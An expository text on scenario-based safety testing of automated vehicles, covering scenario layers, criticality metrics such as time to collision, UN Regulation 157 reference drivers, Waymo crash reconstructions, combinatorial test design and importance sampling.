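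A recording car's sensors measure the distance to other vehicles. Suppose a car cut in and the recorded distance to it fell from 25 metres to 15, then to 8. If a simulator reproduced those distances, the other car would end up 8 metres ahead however hard the tested system braked. To turn recordings into tests, Pütz, Zlocki and colleagues therefore convert relative distances into absolute paths along the road in *Database Approach for the Sign-Off Process of Highly Automated Vehicles*, so that the system can change the outcome.

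### Six layers of surroundings

The four parameters of the cut-in describe only the two cars, but a simulator also needs a road, weather and light. A logical scenario that gives no ranges for these has to hold them constant. For example, in *Scenario-based Verification and Validation of Automated Transportation Systems* (Neurohr and Möhlmann, 2022), the abstract scenario of a car hitting an obstacle does not mention lane width, but the logical version has to give a range for it, 3 to 3.75 metres.

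To keep track of everything that might vary, engineers sort the surroundings into layers. The scheme began with four layers, and researchers extended it to six for the motorways of PEGASUS. Scholtes, Westhofen and colleagues (2020), in *6-Layer Model for a Structured Description and Categorization of Urban Traffic*, revised it for cities:

| Layer | Examples | In the cut-in |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Road network and traffic guidance | Lanes, bends, potholes, markings, signs | Straight motorway, lanes 3.5 m wide |
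| 2. Roadside structures | Buildings, trees, guardrails | Guardrail |
| 3. Temporary modifications of layers 1 and 2 | Roadworks signs, a fallen tree | None |
| 4. Dynamic objects | Vehicles (even parked ones), pedestrians, animals | Both cars, and all four parameters |
| 5. Environmental conditions | Rain, fog, light, ice on the road | Dry, daylight |
| 6. Digital information | Radio messages between vehicles, the state of traffic lights | None |

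Scholtes and colleagues compare the first three layers to a game board and the fourth to the pieces. A tree is in layer 2 while it stands beside the road, in layer 4 while it is falling, and in layer 3 once it lies across the lane. A traffic light is in two layers at once because its post is road equipment, which belongs to layer 1, and the colour it shows is digital information, which belongs to layer 6.

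The model describes only what anyone could observe, not intentions or individual points of view. For example, it has no entry for "hidden pedestrian", so engineers have to work out from the positions of the child, the van and the car that the van blocks the car's view. Because the description doesn't depend on any particular car's sensors, it can be used to test both a car with a camera on the roof and one with a camera behind the windscreen, even though the child will come into view of the two cameras at different moments.

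Layers also let engineers vary one thing at a time. They can keep the two cars' movements in a cut-in fixed and change only the weather. They can also leave out layers a test doesn't need. Scholtes and colleagues note that engineers can omit roadside structures and weather when testing the software that plans manoeuvres, but not when testing the software that recognises objects.

Engineers have a strong reason to leave layers out, because each added parameter multiplies the number of scenarios to test. Ten values for each of the four cut-in parameters make 10,000 concrete scenarios, which a simulator can manage. The PEGASUS traffic-jam example has ten parameters, including curve radius, rainfall and raindrop size, and ten values for each would make 10 billion. A tester who keeps the weather constant saves a lot of computing, but then needs another argument that the car can handle a cut-in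 in the rain.

### Where scenario types come from

Levels and layers help engineers describe a situation, but someone first has to think of it or find it.

Experts can derive scenario types from traffic law, standards and hazard analysis, in which they ask what would happen if each function failed in each situation. They can be thorough when the operating area is small. Menzel and colleagues cite a study of a driverless vehicle that protects roadworks on motorway hard shoulders, in which researchers analysed every combination of scenario elements together with descriptions of functional failures. PEGASUS researchers also derived motorway scenarios from geometry, by asking which part of the automated car another vehicle could hit and where that vehicle started. A cut-in, for example, is a front collision with a vehicle that started in another lane. This scheme is systematic, but it leaves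 out crashes that involve only one vehicle, such as a car sliding off an icy bend.

Experts know about low sun, wet roads and lorries with reflective doors, but they tend to miss some combinations of these because nobody can go through them all. A computer can, if the experts first write down their knowledge as an ontology, a formal vocabulary of things and the relations between them. *Using Ontologies for the Formalization and Recognition of Criticality for Automated Driving* (2022) builds one for city traffic, based on the six layers. The computer can combine only what the ontology contains, so it will produce no scenarios with electric scooters if nobody entered them.

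Crash records cover events that caused harm. They are compact because they include only the crash and a short time before it, but Pütz and colleagues warn that they may give only a rudimentary description of the surroundings and of what other road users did. They also contain few of the situations that human drivers handle easily, so they are a poor source for finding mistakes that only a computer would make, such as mistaking a picture of a cyclist on the back of a van for a real cyclist.

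Recorded driving includes situations that ended safely. Pütz and colleagues describe how the PEGASUS database processes these recordings. After converting them to a common format, the software calculates quantities the sensors did not measure directly, such as the time left before a collision. It then estimates how likely the traffic at each moment is to match each scenario type, cuts out the matching clips, and groups them into logical scenarios. Each cut-in clip adds a gap and a pair of speeds to the distributions. With enough clips, engineers can estimate how often drivers cut in at less than 25 metres, which they cannot determine from expert discussion.

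Recordings often miss rare events. If a situation occurs once in a million kilometres, a data set of 100,000 km has less than a 10% chance of containing it. The choice of what to record matters too. Neurohr and colleagues (2020) point out that data-driven methods assume that everything relevant leaves a trace in the data. A file of positions and speeds can show that a car braked late, but not that the sun dazzled its driver.

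Recordings of human drivers also cannot show the dangers that automation itself introduces, such as mode confusion, in which the person at the wheel is wrong about whether they or the system is driving. Pütz and colleagues suggest addressing this with driving-simulator studies and constant updates to the database.

Language models are the newest source of scenarios. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, gave a model running on a laptop an autonomous system's safety requirements and descriptions of the system and its surroundings. The model wrote scenarios, a second model criticised them, and a simulator ran the improved versions. Depending on the scores, the first model either wrote variants of a revealing case or tried something new. In simulation, the method found more edge cases and more hazards than the baseline methods.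 The result is encouraging for motorway traffic, but the scenarios were layouts of obstacles, waypoints and goals, so it does not show how well the method would work there.

A language model may well suggest combinations of conditions that no committee would list, and it can keep generating more. But it cannot reliably estimate how often a combination occurs on a given road. It also depends on the simulator for feedback. If the simulator does not reproduce glare on a wet road, a scenario with a wet road and low sun will appear harmless, and the model will generate different scenarios instead.

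Data and expert knowledge have different gaps, so it makes sense to combine them. VVM (2022), a successor project to PEGASUS that studied city intersections, used data to find conditions that often accompany dangerous situations, then used expert knowledge to look for the causes. The researchers wrote these causes into abstract scenarios. Among other checks, they looked at whether they had explained every such condition in the data. This is a sensible way to test the explanations, but it doesn't test the data itself.

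Even a complete set of scenario types would not in itself reduce the amount of testing. Neurohr and colleagues observe that the work shrinks only when engineers can justify leaving out some types or treating many concrete scenarios within a type as equivalent. Neurohr and Möhlmann give the example of following a red car on a motorway, which adds little after a test with a yellow one. This is surely true for the software that plans braking, but for a camera system, a white car in snow or a grey one in fog could be a different test. Two cut-ins with the same speeds and gap may therefore be equivalent for one part of the vehicle but not for another.

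## How performance in a scenario is judged

In the earlier cut-in example, the automated car is travelling at 30 m/s when a car doing 20 m/s moves into its lane 25 metres ahead. Engineers have to decide what counts as a pass before they can use this scenario as a test.

The simplest criterion is that the cars do not collide. However, under this criterion a car that slows smoothly scores the same as one that comes within centimetres of the other's bumper, and a car fails even if no driver could have avoided the crash. Testers therefore also compute criticality metrics, which measure how close a run came to a collision. They compare the system with a reference driver model, a formula for how a careful human would have reacted, and check whether the car obeyed traffic rules.

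### Time to collision

The most familiar criticality metric is time to collision (TTC), the gap divided by the closing speed. It gives the time until impact if neither car changes speed. In the example, the closing speed is 10 m/s and the TTC is 2.5 seconds when the other car cuts in.

Suppose a human driver starts to react at that moment and needs 0.75 seconds before the brakes come on. The gap has then shrunk by 7.5 metres to 17.5. To lose a closing speed v within a distance d, a car must brake at v²/2d, which here is 100/35, or about 2.9 m/s². An attentive driver can manage that easily. Closer cut-ins quickly become much harder:

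| Gap when the driver starts to react | TTC | Gap when braking starts | Braking needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m | 2.5 s | 17.5 m | 2.9 m/s² |
| 20 m | 2.0 s | 12.5 m | 4.0 m/s² |
| 15 m | 1.5 s | 7.5 m | 6.7 m/s² |
| 10 m | 1.0 s | 2.5 m | 20 m/s² |

If the driver can brake at 7.6 m/s², the crash becomes unavoidable at gaps below about 14 metres. Allowing 0.6 seconds for the brakes to reach full force raises that limit to 17 metres. Whether a crash counts as avoidable by a careful human therefore depends on small assumptions about the human.

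Testers also have to choose the threshold for passing. If the automated car in the 25-metre cut-in brakes at 3 m/s² after 0.75 seconds, it ends up 0.8 metres from the other car, and its TTC falls to about 0.7 seconds. If it brakes at 4 m/s², it stays at least 5 metres away, and its TTC never falls below 1.6 seconds. A tester who requires a TTC of at least 1 second would fail the car at 3 m/s² but pass it at 4 m/s². *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) tests a simulated automated vehicle in situations taken from real crashes. It uses a generalised form of TTC and counts a run as free of risk only above 2.0. Under a 2-second threshold, the car in the cut-in would fail however hard it braked, because its TTC has already fallen to 1.75 seconds when braking begins.

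One way to make the threshold less arbitrary, which Neurohr and colleagues mention in their 2020 paper, is to fit it to recorded situations that people have labelled as critical or harmless. The threshold then depends on human judgement, which other people can at least check.

A more serious weakness is that TTC does not detect some dangers at all. A car following 5 metres behind another at 30 m/s has an infinite TTC as long as both hold the same speed, although its driver could not avoid a crash if the car in front braked hard. Time headway, the gap divided by the following car's speed, does detect this danger, since it is only 0.17 seconds. But headway does not include closing speed, so it can't replace TTC. Neurohr and colleagues conclude that testers need several metrics, each for a different kind of danger. This matters even more when a program searches for dangerous scenarios by optimising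 a metric, because it will not look for dangers that the metric does not measure.

### The careful driver in UN Regulation 157

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) shows how a regulator can define careful human driving in numbers. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive at up to 130 km/h on roads without pedestrians, cyclists or oncoming traffic in the same carriageway. These systems must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". A proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, would reword this requirement but keep the same test.

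The same idea underlies the safety framework of the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association and appears in ISO 34502, the international standard for scenario-based safety evaluation. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022) explain in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* that the draft of ISO 34502 let developers choose between two kinds of safety goal. They could cap the rate of hazardous behaviour, for example at less than once in a given number of hours, or require the system to prevent every accident that a model of "a competent and careful human driver" would prevent.

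The test should include situations that are "foreseeable", and the system must avoid crashing in those that are also "preventable". The regulation does not define "foreseeable", so testers have to decide how extreme a cut-in can be before they exclude it. As guidance on what is preventable, the regulation offers two driver models and applies them to cut-ins, to a car ahead that swerves out and reveals an obstacle, and to a car ahead that brakes suddenly. If the model crashes in simulation, the scenario counts as unpreventable, but the regulation still requires the system to avoid the crash if it safely can.

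*Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) traces the older model to the Japanese association. The model has fixed delays. The simulated driver ignores a neighbouring car until its centre is more than 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane. The driver then takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and 0.75 seconds to start braking, and reaches full braking of 0.774 g (7.6 m/s²) after another 0.6 seconds. In a cut-in, the driver brakes only once the TTC is below 2 seconds.

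In the example, the other car moves sideways at 1 m/s from the middle of a 3.5-metre lane. The fixed-delay driver starts to brake about 0.7 seconds after the other car reaches the lane marking. The gap is then 18 metres, of which the driver needs 9.5. This driver could cope with any gap of at least about 16 metres when the other car reaches the marking. If the other car moved sideways at 2 m/s, this minimum would rise to about 19 metres, because the driver's delays stay the same at any sideways speed.

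The other, the fuzzy safety model, represents a driver who anticipates trouble and brakes in proportion to it. It checks whether the neighbouring car, at its current sideways speed, would reach the automated car's path before the automated car has passed. If so, it compares the gap with the distances that comfortable braking (4 m/s²) and hard braking (6 m/s²) would require. The reaction time is again 0.75 seconds, but it can start as soon as the neighbouring car begins to move sideways. In the example, this driver is already braking at 4 m/s² when the neighbouring car reaches the marking.

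The regulation also contains a direct rule for cut-ins. The system must avoid the collision if the TTC exceeds

v/(2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where v is the closing speed and the clock starts when the intruding car's front tyre is 0.3 metres over the lane marking. The formula is the braking calculation from above divided by v, with braking of 6 m/s² and a delay of 0.35 seconds. At a closing speed of 10 m/s it gives 1.18 seconds, or about 12 metres. Since the other car takes 0.3 seconds to get from the marking to that point, this corresponds to a gap of about 15 metres at the marking, slightly stricter than the fixed-delay driver's 16.

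But the rule applies only if the sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. When a car moves sideways at 2 m/s from the middle of its lane, the movement is visible for less than 0.6 seconds, so the rule sets no limit for the most abrupt cut-ins. In such cases, the regulation requires only that the system not switch off or unreasonably change its strategy.

### Testing the reference drivers

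A reference driver is useful only if it resembles a careful human. Olleja and colleagues checked whether reference driver models do, using 38 near-crashes from an American study that had recorded more than 3,000 volunteers in ordinary driving. In each near-crash, a slower car had cut in abruptly and the volunteer had braked in time. The researchers reconstructed how the vehicles moved, removed the volunteer's braking, and let each model drive instead. Without any braking, 24 of the 38 would have ended in a crash.

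The fixed-delay model braked later than the human in 27 of the 34 events in which it reacted, typically by half a second. It crashed in three events, all with the other car moving sideways fast. The fuzzy model never crashed, but it braked earlier than the human in 28 of the 38 events, by more than 2 seconds in five of them. It once braked for a car that was still two lanes away.

The regulation's formulas show why the fuzzy model brakes so readily. Suppose a car 100 metres ahead in the next lane is travelling at 20 m/s and drifts sideways at 0.2 m/s, as cars do without changing lanes. A car travelling at 30 m/s under the fuzzy model would brake at about 1 m/s², though few human drivers would notice the drift.

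The comparison slightly favours the humans, because a near-crash is by definition a case in which the human avoided a crash. The bias is probably small, since only three of the 685 events the researchers started with were crashes. Two thirds of the volunteers in the sample were under 35, and Olleja and colleagues suspect that the volunteers were no more careful than average, so a "competent and careful" driver should have done at least as well.

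If the reference driver reacts too slowly, it classifies avoidable crashes as unpreventable, and an unsafe system can pass. If it brakes at every slight sideways movement of another car, it may avoid crashes that no human could, and a system as good as a careful human can fail. Slowness is the more worrying error, but it is also easier to fix. Olleja and colleagues suggest making the response depend on urgency, for example on how fast the other car is moving sideways.

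### Waymo's simulations of fatal crashes

Waymo has used reconstructed crashes to compare its system with human drivers. In *Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes* (2021), its researchers Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues reconstructed 72 of the fatal crashes that happened from 2008 to 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, where the company runs driverless taxis. They then replaced the human drivers, one at a time, with a simulation of Waymo's system. The system replaced the initiator, the road user whose unexpected move led to the crash, in 52 simulations, and the responder, who had to deal with that move, in 39.

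In the initiator role, the system avoided every crash, and Scanlon and colleagues note that it did so without urgent manoeuvres. This result is less impressive because the system could avoid causing some crashes simply by obeying traffic rules, such as stopping at red lights. In the responder role, it avoided 82% of the crashes and made another 10% less severe. In the remaining 8%, it was struck from behind, as the human driver had been.

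These are crashes that humans failed to avoid, so the sample leaves out situations that humans handle without thinking but a computer may get wrong. The researchers also had to work from police reports, and they acknowledge that simulating each crash only once leaves uncertainty about how the system would really perform.

A later study replaced the comparison with real, sometimes impaired drivers by a comparison with an ideal one. Waymo's reference driver is called NIEON, for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict". No such person exists, since everyone looks away from the road now and then. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, took the 16 responder cases in which Waymo's system had got into a conflict and ran the NIEON model in each:

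| | Waymo's system | NIEON model |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes avoided, of 16 | 12 (75%) | 10 (62.5%) |
| Reduction in serious injury risk | 93% | 84% |

The system had the lower injury risk in every case. But it avoided only two more of the 16 crashes than the reference driver did, and the company that built the system also built the simulator and the reference driver. The results also predate their publication, since Kusano and colleagues cited the 84% in 2022. The study is better evidence that an attentive driver would have prevented most of these deaths than that Waymo's system beats such a driver. The taxis' record in real traffic is separate evidence.

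NIEON's response time depends on how quickly the surprising event develops, which avoids one fault of the fixed-delay model. As Kusano and colleagues describe it, the model simulates braking, swerving left and swerving right, then counts the best outcome. This gives the modelled human an advantage over a real driver, who has to pick one. Waymo sets a faster response time for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for those with vehicles, so the standard is stricter where people are least protected. Waymo chooses these settings itself and therefore controls how demanding the standard is.

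### Crashes that were avoidable a few seconds earlier

In the 16-case study, the NIEON driver starts from the situation Waymo's system was in when the conflict began, including its speed and position, according to the version of the paper by Scanlon and colleagues on Waymo's website. This isolates the emergency response, but it can also leave careless driving before the conflict unpenalized.

Suppose the automated car is passing a slow queue in the next lane at 30 m/s when a car doing 20 m/s pulls out 12 metres ahead. After 0.75 seconds the gap is only 4.5 metres, and avoiding a crash would take braking of 11 m/s². A reference driver starting from the same moment also crashes, so the scenario counts as unpreventable and the system is not faulted. But a careful driver might have expected someone to pull out and slowed to 25 m/s beforehand. With the same 12-metre gap and 0.75-second delay,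 braking at 1.5 m/s² would then have avoided the crash.

The PEGASUS project dealt with this by evaluating each test in four stages, which according to Neurohr and colleagues covered safety distances, absence of collision, causality and mitigation. A car can therefore fail by coming too close to something without hitting it, and after a collision the testers still ask whether the system caused it and whether it reduced the harm. In the 12-metre cut-in, testers would ask at the causality stage why the car was going so fast. The answer still depends on what they think a careful driver would have expected, which is harder to put into a formula than braking.

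Traffic rules fill part of the gap, because many concern driving before anything has gone wrong. Regulation 157 requires the system to obey the rules of the country it is driving in, and to anticipate the behaviour of pedestrians and cars that may cut in. At 60 km/h it must keep at least 26.7 metres, or 1.6 seconds, behind the car ahead. Above that speed the national rules on distance apply. OICA and CLEPA's *UN R157* (2026), a proposal from the car makers' and suppliers' associations, would require manufacturers to explain how they identified each country's rules and what they tested there. A UN working party has approved the proposal with amendments.

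Checking rule compliance automatically is difficult because the rules have exceptions. When another car cuts in closely, the automated car can fall below its required following distance through no fault of its own, so the regulation lets it restore the distance at the next opportunity, without harsh braking unless there is an emergency. The regulation also allows it to cross a lane marking to let an ambulance through. A program that flagged every short gap and every crossed line would mark good driving as a failure. Obeying the rules also does not guarantee safety, since a car can stay in its lane and within the speed limit and still hit someone it failed to detect.

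### Why a pass ratio is not a safety rate

The easiest way to summarise the results of thousands of scenarios is to report the share passed. Neurohr and colleagues accept such a ratio for comfort functions but doubt that it suits safety goals.

The ratio depends on which values the testers choose. At the speeds in the example, a system that crashes whenever the gap is below 16 metres would pass 88% of runs if the testers spread the gaps evenly between 5 and 100 metres, and 94% if they extended the range to 200 metres. The wider range raises the pass rate by adding runs the system passes, without making the system any safer. Neither figure measures how often it would crash in traffic, which depends on how often drivers cut in at less than 16 metres.

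Waymo's method isn't designed to estimate a crash rate on the road, and its scenarios aren't weighted by how often they occur. Kusano and colleagues leave out most scenarios that are too easy or impossible for the reference driver, because the automated vehicle and the reference driver would get the same result. To check that the remaining scenarios are informative, they vary the reference driver's response time and add scenarios where its failure rate doesn't change significantly. This is a sensible way to compare two drivers, but it makes the share of crashes in the tests even less like the share on the road.

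A system can also have fewer crashes than the reference driver overall but more of one kind. Suppose the reference driver crashes in 90 scenarios with other vehicles and 10 with cyclists, while the system crashes in 60 and 20. The system has 80 crashes instead of 100, but it hits twice as many cyclists. Waymo therefore requires its system to match or beat the reference driver within each group of similar conflicts, and separately for vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists together. Waymo counts both collisions and likely serious injuries, and treats a collision with a child as serious at a lower estimated injury risk (1.5%) than one with an adult pedestrian (10%).

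Grouping reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because a weakness can also go unnoticed inside a group. Kusano and colleagues defend grouping by arguing that no system could practically beat the reference driver in every variation. They are probably right, but the result then depends on which variations the testers include. Riedmaier, Ponn and colleagues (2020), in *Survey on Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Vehicles*, warn regulators against a small set of fixed tests, because manufacturers would tune their cars to pass them and the results might no longer reflect how the cars really drive.

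## Choosing the parameter values to test

A logical scenario contains infinitely many concrete scenarios, because a gap or a speed can take any value in its range. Testers can run only some of them. They can spread their tests over the ranges, choose values that reflect real traffic, or search for values that lead to crashes. Their choice limits what they can conclude from the results.

### Grids

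The simplest method needs only each parameter's range. The tester picks a few evenly spaced values for each parameter and runs every combination. The results show where in those ranges the system passes and where it fails.

With many parameters, the number of combinations becomes unmanageable. *Open-Source Tool Based Framework for Automated Performance Evaluation of an AD Function* (Konthala, Becker and Eckstein, 2024) calls this "parameter space explosion". The PEGASUS traffic-jam scenario, for example, has ten parameters with ten values each, which gives 10 billion combinations. At one second per test, one computer would need 317 years to run them all. A thousand computers would need about four months to test one version of the software in this one scenario type. One second per test is also optimistic, because Riedmaier and colleagues put the typical length of a scenario at about ten seconds,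 so the simulator would have to run ten times faster than real time.

Grids therefore suit scenarios with few parameters. Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat (2026), in *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles*, ran 1,880 simulations of emergencies at a T-junction, varying only the car's speed, the time to collision and the friction of the road. That is about as dense as a grid with twelve values per parameter. An intermediate mode, in which the car makes a crash less severe instead of avoiding it, accounted for only 1.9% of the feasible combinations. A grid with three values per parameter has only 27 points and could easily have missed it.

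Failures can also lie between the tested values. Ten evenly spaced gaps from 5 to 100 metres include 15.6 and 26.1 metres but nothing in between, so a system that fails only at gaps of 17 to 25 metres would pass all ten tests. Finer spacing would reveal the fault, but Neurohr and colleagues point out that a very fine grid produces many redundant tests.

Konthala and colleagues reduced the number of tests by varying one property of the road at a time, such as lane width or the angle of a junction, and keeping the others constant. Ten parameters with ten values each then need only 91 tests. But this method misses failures that occur only when two parameters have unusual values at once. For example, a car may handle a wet road or a short gap, but fail when the two are combined.

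### Covering every pair or triple

Combinatorial testing is a compromise between varying one parameter at a time and running every combination. The tester lists a few values for each parameter and requires every pair of values from different parameters to occur together in at least one test. An algorithm then looks for a short list of tests, called a covering array, that meets this requirement.

Suppose a cut-in can happen in dry weather or rain, by day or night, and with a car or a lorry. There are eight combinations, but four tests cover every pair:

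| Test | Weather | Light | Other vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dry | Day | Car |
| 2 | Dry | Night | Lorry |
| 3 | Rain | Day | Lorry |
| 4 | Rain | Night | Car |

Test 2 will reveal a failure to detect lorries at night, but a system that fails to detect them only at night in the rain will pass all four tests.

The saving grows with the number of parameters, because a single test of ten parameters covers 45 pairs. For the PEGASUS example, a standard construction gives these totals:

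| What the tests cover | Number of tests | Time at one second each |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair of values | 121 | 2 minutes |
| Every triple | 1,331 | 22 minutes |
| Every set of four | 14,641 | 4 hours |
| Every combination | 10 billion | 317 years |

The construction for pairs uses the prime number 11. The parameters and their values are numbered from 0, and each test is defined by two numbers a and b from 0 to 10. In that test, parameter i takes the value a + ib, keeping only the remainder after division by 11. The values of any two parameters determine a and b, so the 121 tests cover every pair of values exactly once. Each parameter has only ten values, so any of the ten can replace the eleventh. No list can be shorter than 100 tests, since any two parameters have 100 pairs of values. Finding the shortest list is an NP-hard problem, as *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving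 Systems* (2021) notes, so no known method solves it quickly in every large case.

Practical tools produce a good list of tests, though not necessarily the best one. *ComOpT* (2021) describes a program that repeatedly picks the test covering the most combinations that earlier tests haven't covered. If the first test has a car driving straight ahead on a straight road in sunshine, the next might have it making a U-turn at a T-junction in rain. According to *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022), the program found many failures in Apollo, the open-source driving system of the Chinese company Baidu.

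The method relies on failures depending on only a few parameters at once. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) cites studies in which combinations of two to four inputs were enough to find more than 90% of software failures. Those studies concerned software in general, and driving failures may depend on more parameters. Whether a cut-in ends in a crash already depends on the gap, both cars' speeds and the sideways speed, and rain would add a fifth parameter.

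A covering array of speeds and gaps has the same holes between values as a grid. The 2019 paper therefore uses covering arrays for categories and a failure search for continuous quantities. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes another remedy. The array selects an interval for each parameter, and the tester draws random values within it. A clustering algorithm then groups similar draws and keeps one representative of each group.

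### Random draws from traffic

Monte Carlo simulation draws scenarios at random, with the same frequencies as in traffic. If 3 of 10,000 simulated cut-ins end in a crash, the estimated failure rate is 3 in 10,000.

The number of runs depends on how rare the failure is. In *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*, Ding Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016) give it as

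n ≈ (z/β)² × (1 − p)/p

where p is the failure probability, β is the acceptable relative error and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For an error of 20%, this is roughly 96/p, so the tester needs to see about 96 failures, just as Kalra and Paddock needed about 96 deaths. The number of parameters does not appear in the formula, so random draws avoid the parameter explosion. But a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 takes 960,000 runs, or 11 days at one second each, and a rate of one in a million takes three years.

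The method also needs a measured distribution of the parameters, including how they vary together. Ding Zhao and colleagues had data on 403,581 lane changes from instrumented cars around Ann Arbor, Michigan. The car cutting in was the slower one in 173,692 of them. At a given speed, the gap and the time to collision were almost independent. Because the closing speed is the gap divided by the time to collision, drivers who cut in close tended to have a low closing speed. A tester who drew gaps and closing speeds independently would therefore generate too many dangerous cut-ins and overestimate the crash rate.

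In *Scenario Parameter Generation Method and Scenario Representativeness Metric*, de Gelder, Hof and colleagues (2022) warn that too few parameters oversimplify a scenario, while too many make the joint distribution impossible to estimate from the available recordings. They start with a detailed description, such as the other car's speed at every moment, and reduce it to the few numbers that account for most of the variation between recordings. They then estimate the distribution by placing a small bell curve around each recorded scenario and adding the curves together. Scenarios drawn from this distribution resemble the recordings without repeating them.

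Random sampling may find no failures in a good system. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving lorry in simulated motorway cut-ins, with random errors in the perceived position of the other vehicle. None of the 2,000 runs, which took 26 hours, ended in a collision. By the failure-free formula for test miles, this gives 95% confidence only that fewer than about 1 run in 670 would end in one. A simple driver model common in academic research crashed in 40% of runs, so little can be inferred from such models about how hard it is to find failures in commercial software.

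### Importance sampling

Importance sampling deliberately draws dangerous scenarios more often than they occur in traffic, then corrects for it. Let f(x) be the probability of scenario x in traffic and g(x) its probability in the test, which statisticians call the proposal distribution. The estimated failure rate is

p̂ = (1/n) × Σ I(xᵢ) × f(xᵢ)/g(xᵢ)

where I is 1 if the run fails and 0 if it does not. The fraction f/g is the likelihood ratio, or weight. If a kind of cut-in is 500 times as common in the test as in traffic, each crash in it counts as one five-hundredth of a crash.

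Suppose that one cut-in in 1,000 is very close, and that the system crashes in 10% of those and in no others. Its true crash rate is 1 in 10,000. The tester makes half of all tests close cut-ins:

| | Close cut-ins | All others |
|---|---|---|
| Share in traffic (f) | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| Share in the test (g) | 50% | 50% |
| Weight (f/g) | 0.002 | 1.998 |
| Chance of a crash | 10% | 0 |

In 2,000 runs, about 1,000 cut-ins are close and 100 of them end in a crash. Each crash counts as 0.002, so the estimate is 100 × 0.002/2,000, or 1 in 10,000, which is correct.

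The tester can find how many runs this takes by replacing (1 − p)/p in the Monte Carlo formula with E/p² − 1, where E is the average squared weight over all runs, counting runs without a crash as zero. Here E/p² is 20, so the tester needs 96 × 19, or about 1,800 runs, instead of 960,000.

Suppose the system has a second weakness that the tester does not know about. In one cut-in in 1,000, the other driver cuts in at an ordinary distance but then brakes hard, and the system crashes in 10% of these cases too. The true crash rate is now 2 in 10,000. Because so many of the test's 1,800 runs are close cut-ins, only about one run is of this new kind, and there is a 91% chance that the test produces no such crash. The estimate is then about 1 in 10,000, half the true rate, and the tester cannot tell from the results that it is too low. If one such crash does occur, its weight of almost 2 raises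 the estimate to about 12 in 10,000, six times the true rate.

The estimator is still unbiased, since the errors would cancel out over many repetitions of the whole test. But measuring the rate to within 20% would now take 480,000 runs, the same number as with plain random draws. Leaving out the second kind of cut-in altogether would be even worse, because no number of runs would reveal the error.

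The ideal proposal distribution would draw only scenarios in which the vehicle fails, in the same proportions as in traffic, and a single run would give the exact failure rate. But constructing it requires already knowing that rate. Ding Zhao and colleagues used the cross-entropy method to approximate this distribution step by step. They simulated a batch of cut-ins, shifted the proposal towards the dangerous ones, taking account of their weights, and repeated this ten times. They tested a model of adaptive cruise control with emergency braking based on a 2011 Volvo.

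They first measured how often the car came too close to the intruder. To estimate this to within 20% with 80% confidence, they needed 364 runs with importance sampling and 5,900 without, a 16-fold reduction. They reported a larger reduction in miles, 2,770-fold, because the simulations also left out the driving between cut-ins, and the recorded cars met a slower intruder only every 7.6 miles. For crashes, which are rarer, 4,020 simulated miles replaced 47 million miles of ordinary driving. The result was impressive for 2016, but the car's behaviour depended mainly on the gap and the time to collision, the same two quantities that importance sampling adjusted. A system that also has to recognise objects may fail for reasons unrelated to either.

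### From one cut-in to a whole drive

Importance sampling is much harder when the test is a whole drive among many other vehicles. The weight of a drive is then the product of one ratio for each decision by each vehicle, and a product of hundreds of ratios can easily be enormous or almost zero. As a result, a few drives may dominate the estimate, as the single crash did in the example.

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) let the surrounding cars behave naturally almost all the time, which keeps most of the ratios at 1. Only selected cars at selected moments make a dangerous move, such as a sudden lane change. A neural network learns through reinforcement learning (trial and reward) when to trigger these moves. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed because crashes were so rare that the network had almost nothing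 to learn from. Feng and colleagues therefore removed the moments without danger, which made up more than 99% of the training data, and called the method dense learning.

Feng and colleagues tested an automated car on a simulated two-lane motorway in drives of 400 metres. Estimating its crash rate to within 30% took 190 million drives in natural traffic and an average of 91,000 with the trained traffic, about 2,100 times fewer. The trained traffic caused about 20,000 times as many crashes per drive, but after weighting, the estimated rate matched the one from natural traffic. This comparison is strong evidence because they ran 234 million drives in natural traffic to check it.

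They also tested a real car on tracks in Michigan, where it reacted to simulated traffic. They reached the same precision after 156 tests on a motorway track and 117 on an urban one, instead of more than 20 million on each.

Feng and colleagues also describe a poor proposal, which came from a version of the training where the network learned only from drives produced by its own current strategy. The network caused more and more crashes, which looked like progress, but the resulting test underestimated the car's crash rate. A tester without 234 million natural drives for comparison might not have noticed the error.

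### What recent tests achieved

The same Michigan research group has since applied importance sampling to a complete driving system. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source Level 4 system, in a simulated town with traffic lights and roundabouts. They estimated its crash rate at 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. According to an earlier version of the study (2025), this took about 3,500 test drives and 936 hours on several cloud servers with 36 processor cores each.

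Autoware.Universe crashes about once every 330 miles, so it is not a hard case for the method. By the formula above, measuring its crash rate to within 20% would have taken about 32,000 miles of ordinary simulated traffic, compared with about 32 million miles for a system as safe as a human driver. The test also revealed faults. For example, the system stopped unexpectedly at certain roundabouts, and its developers fixed this after Liu and colleagues reported it.

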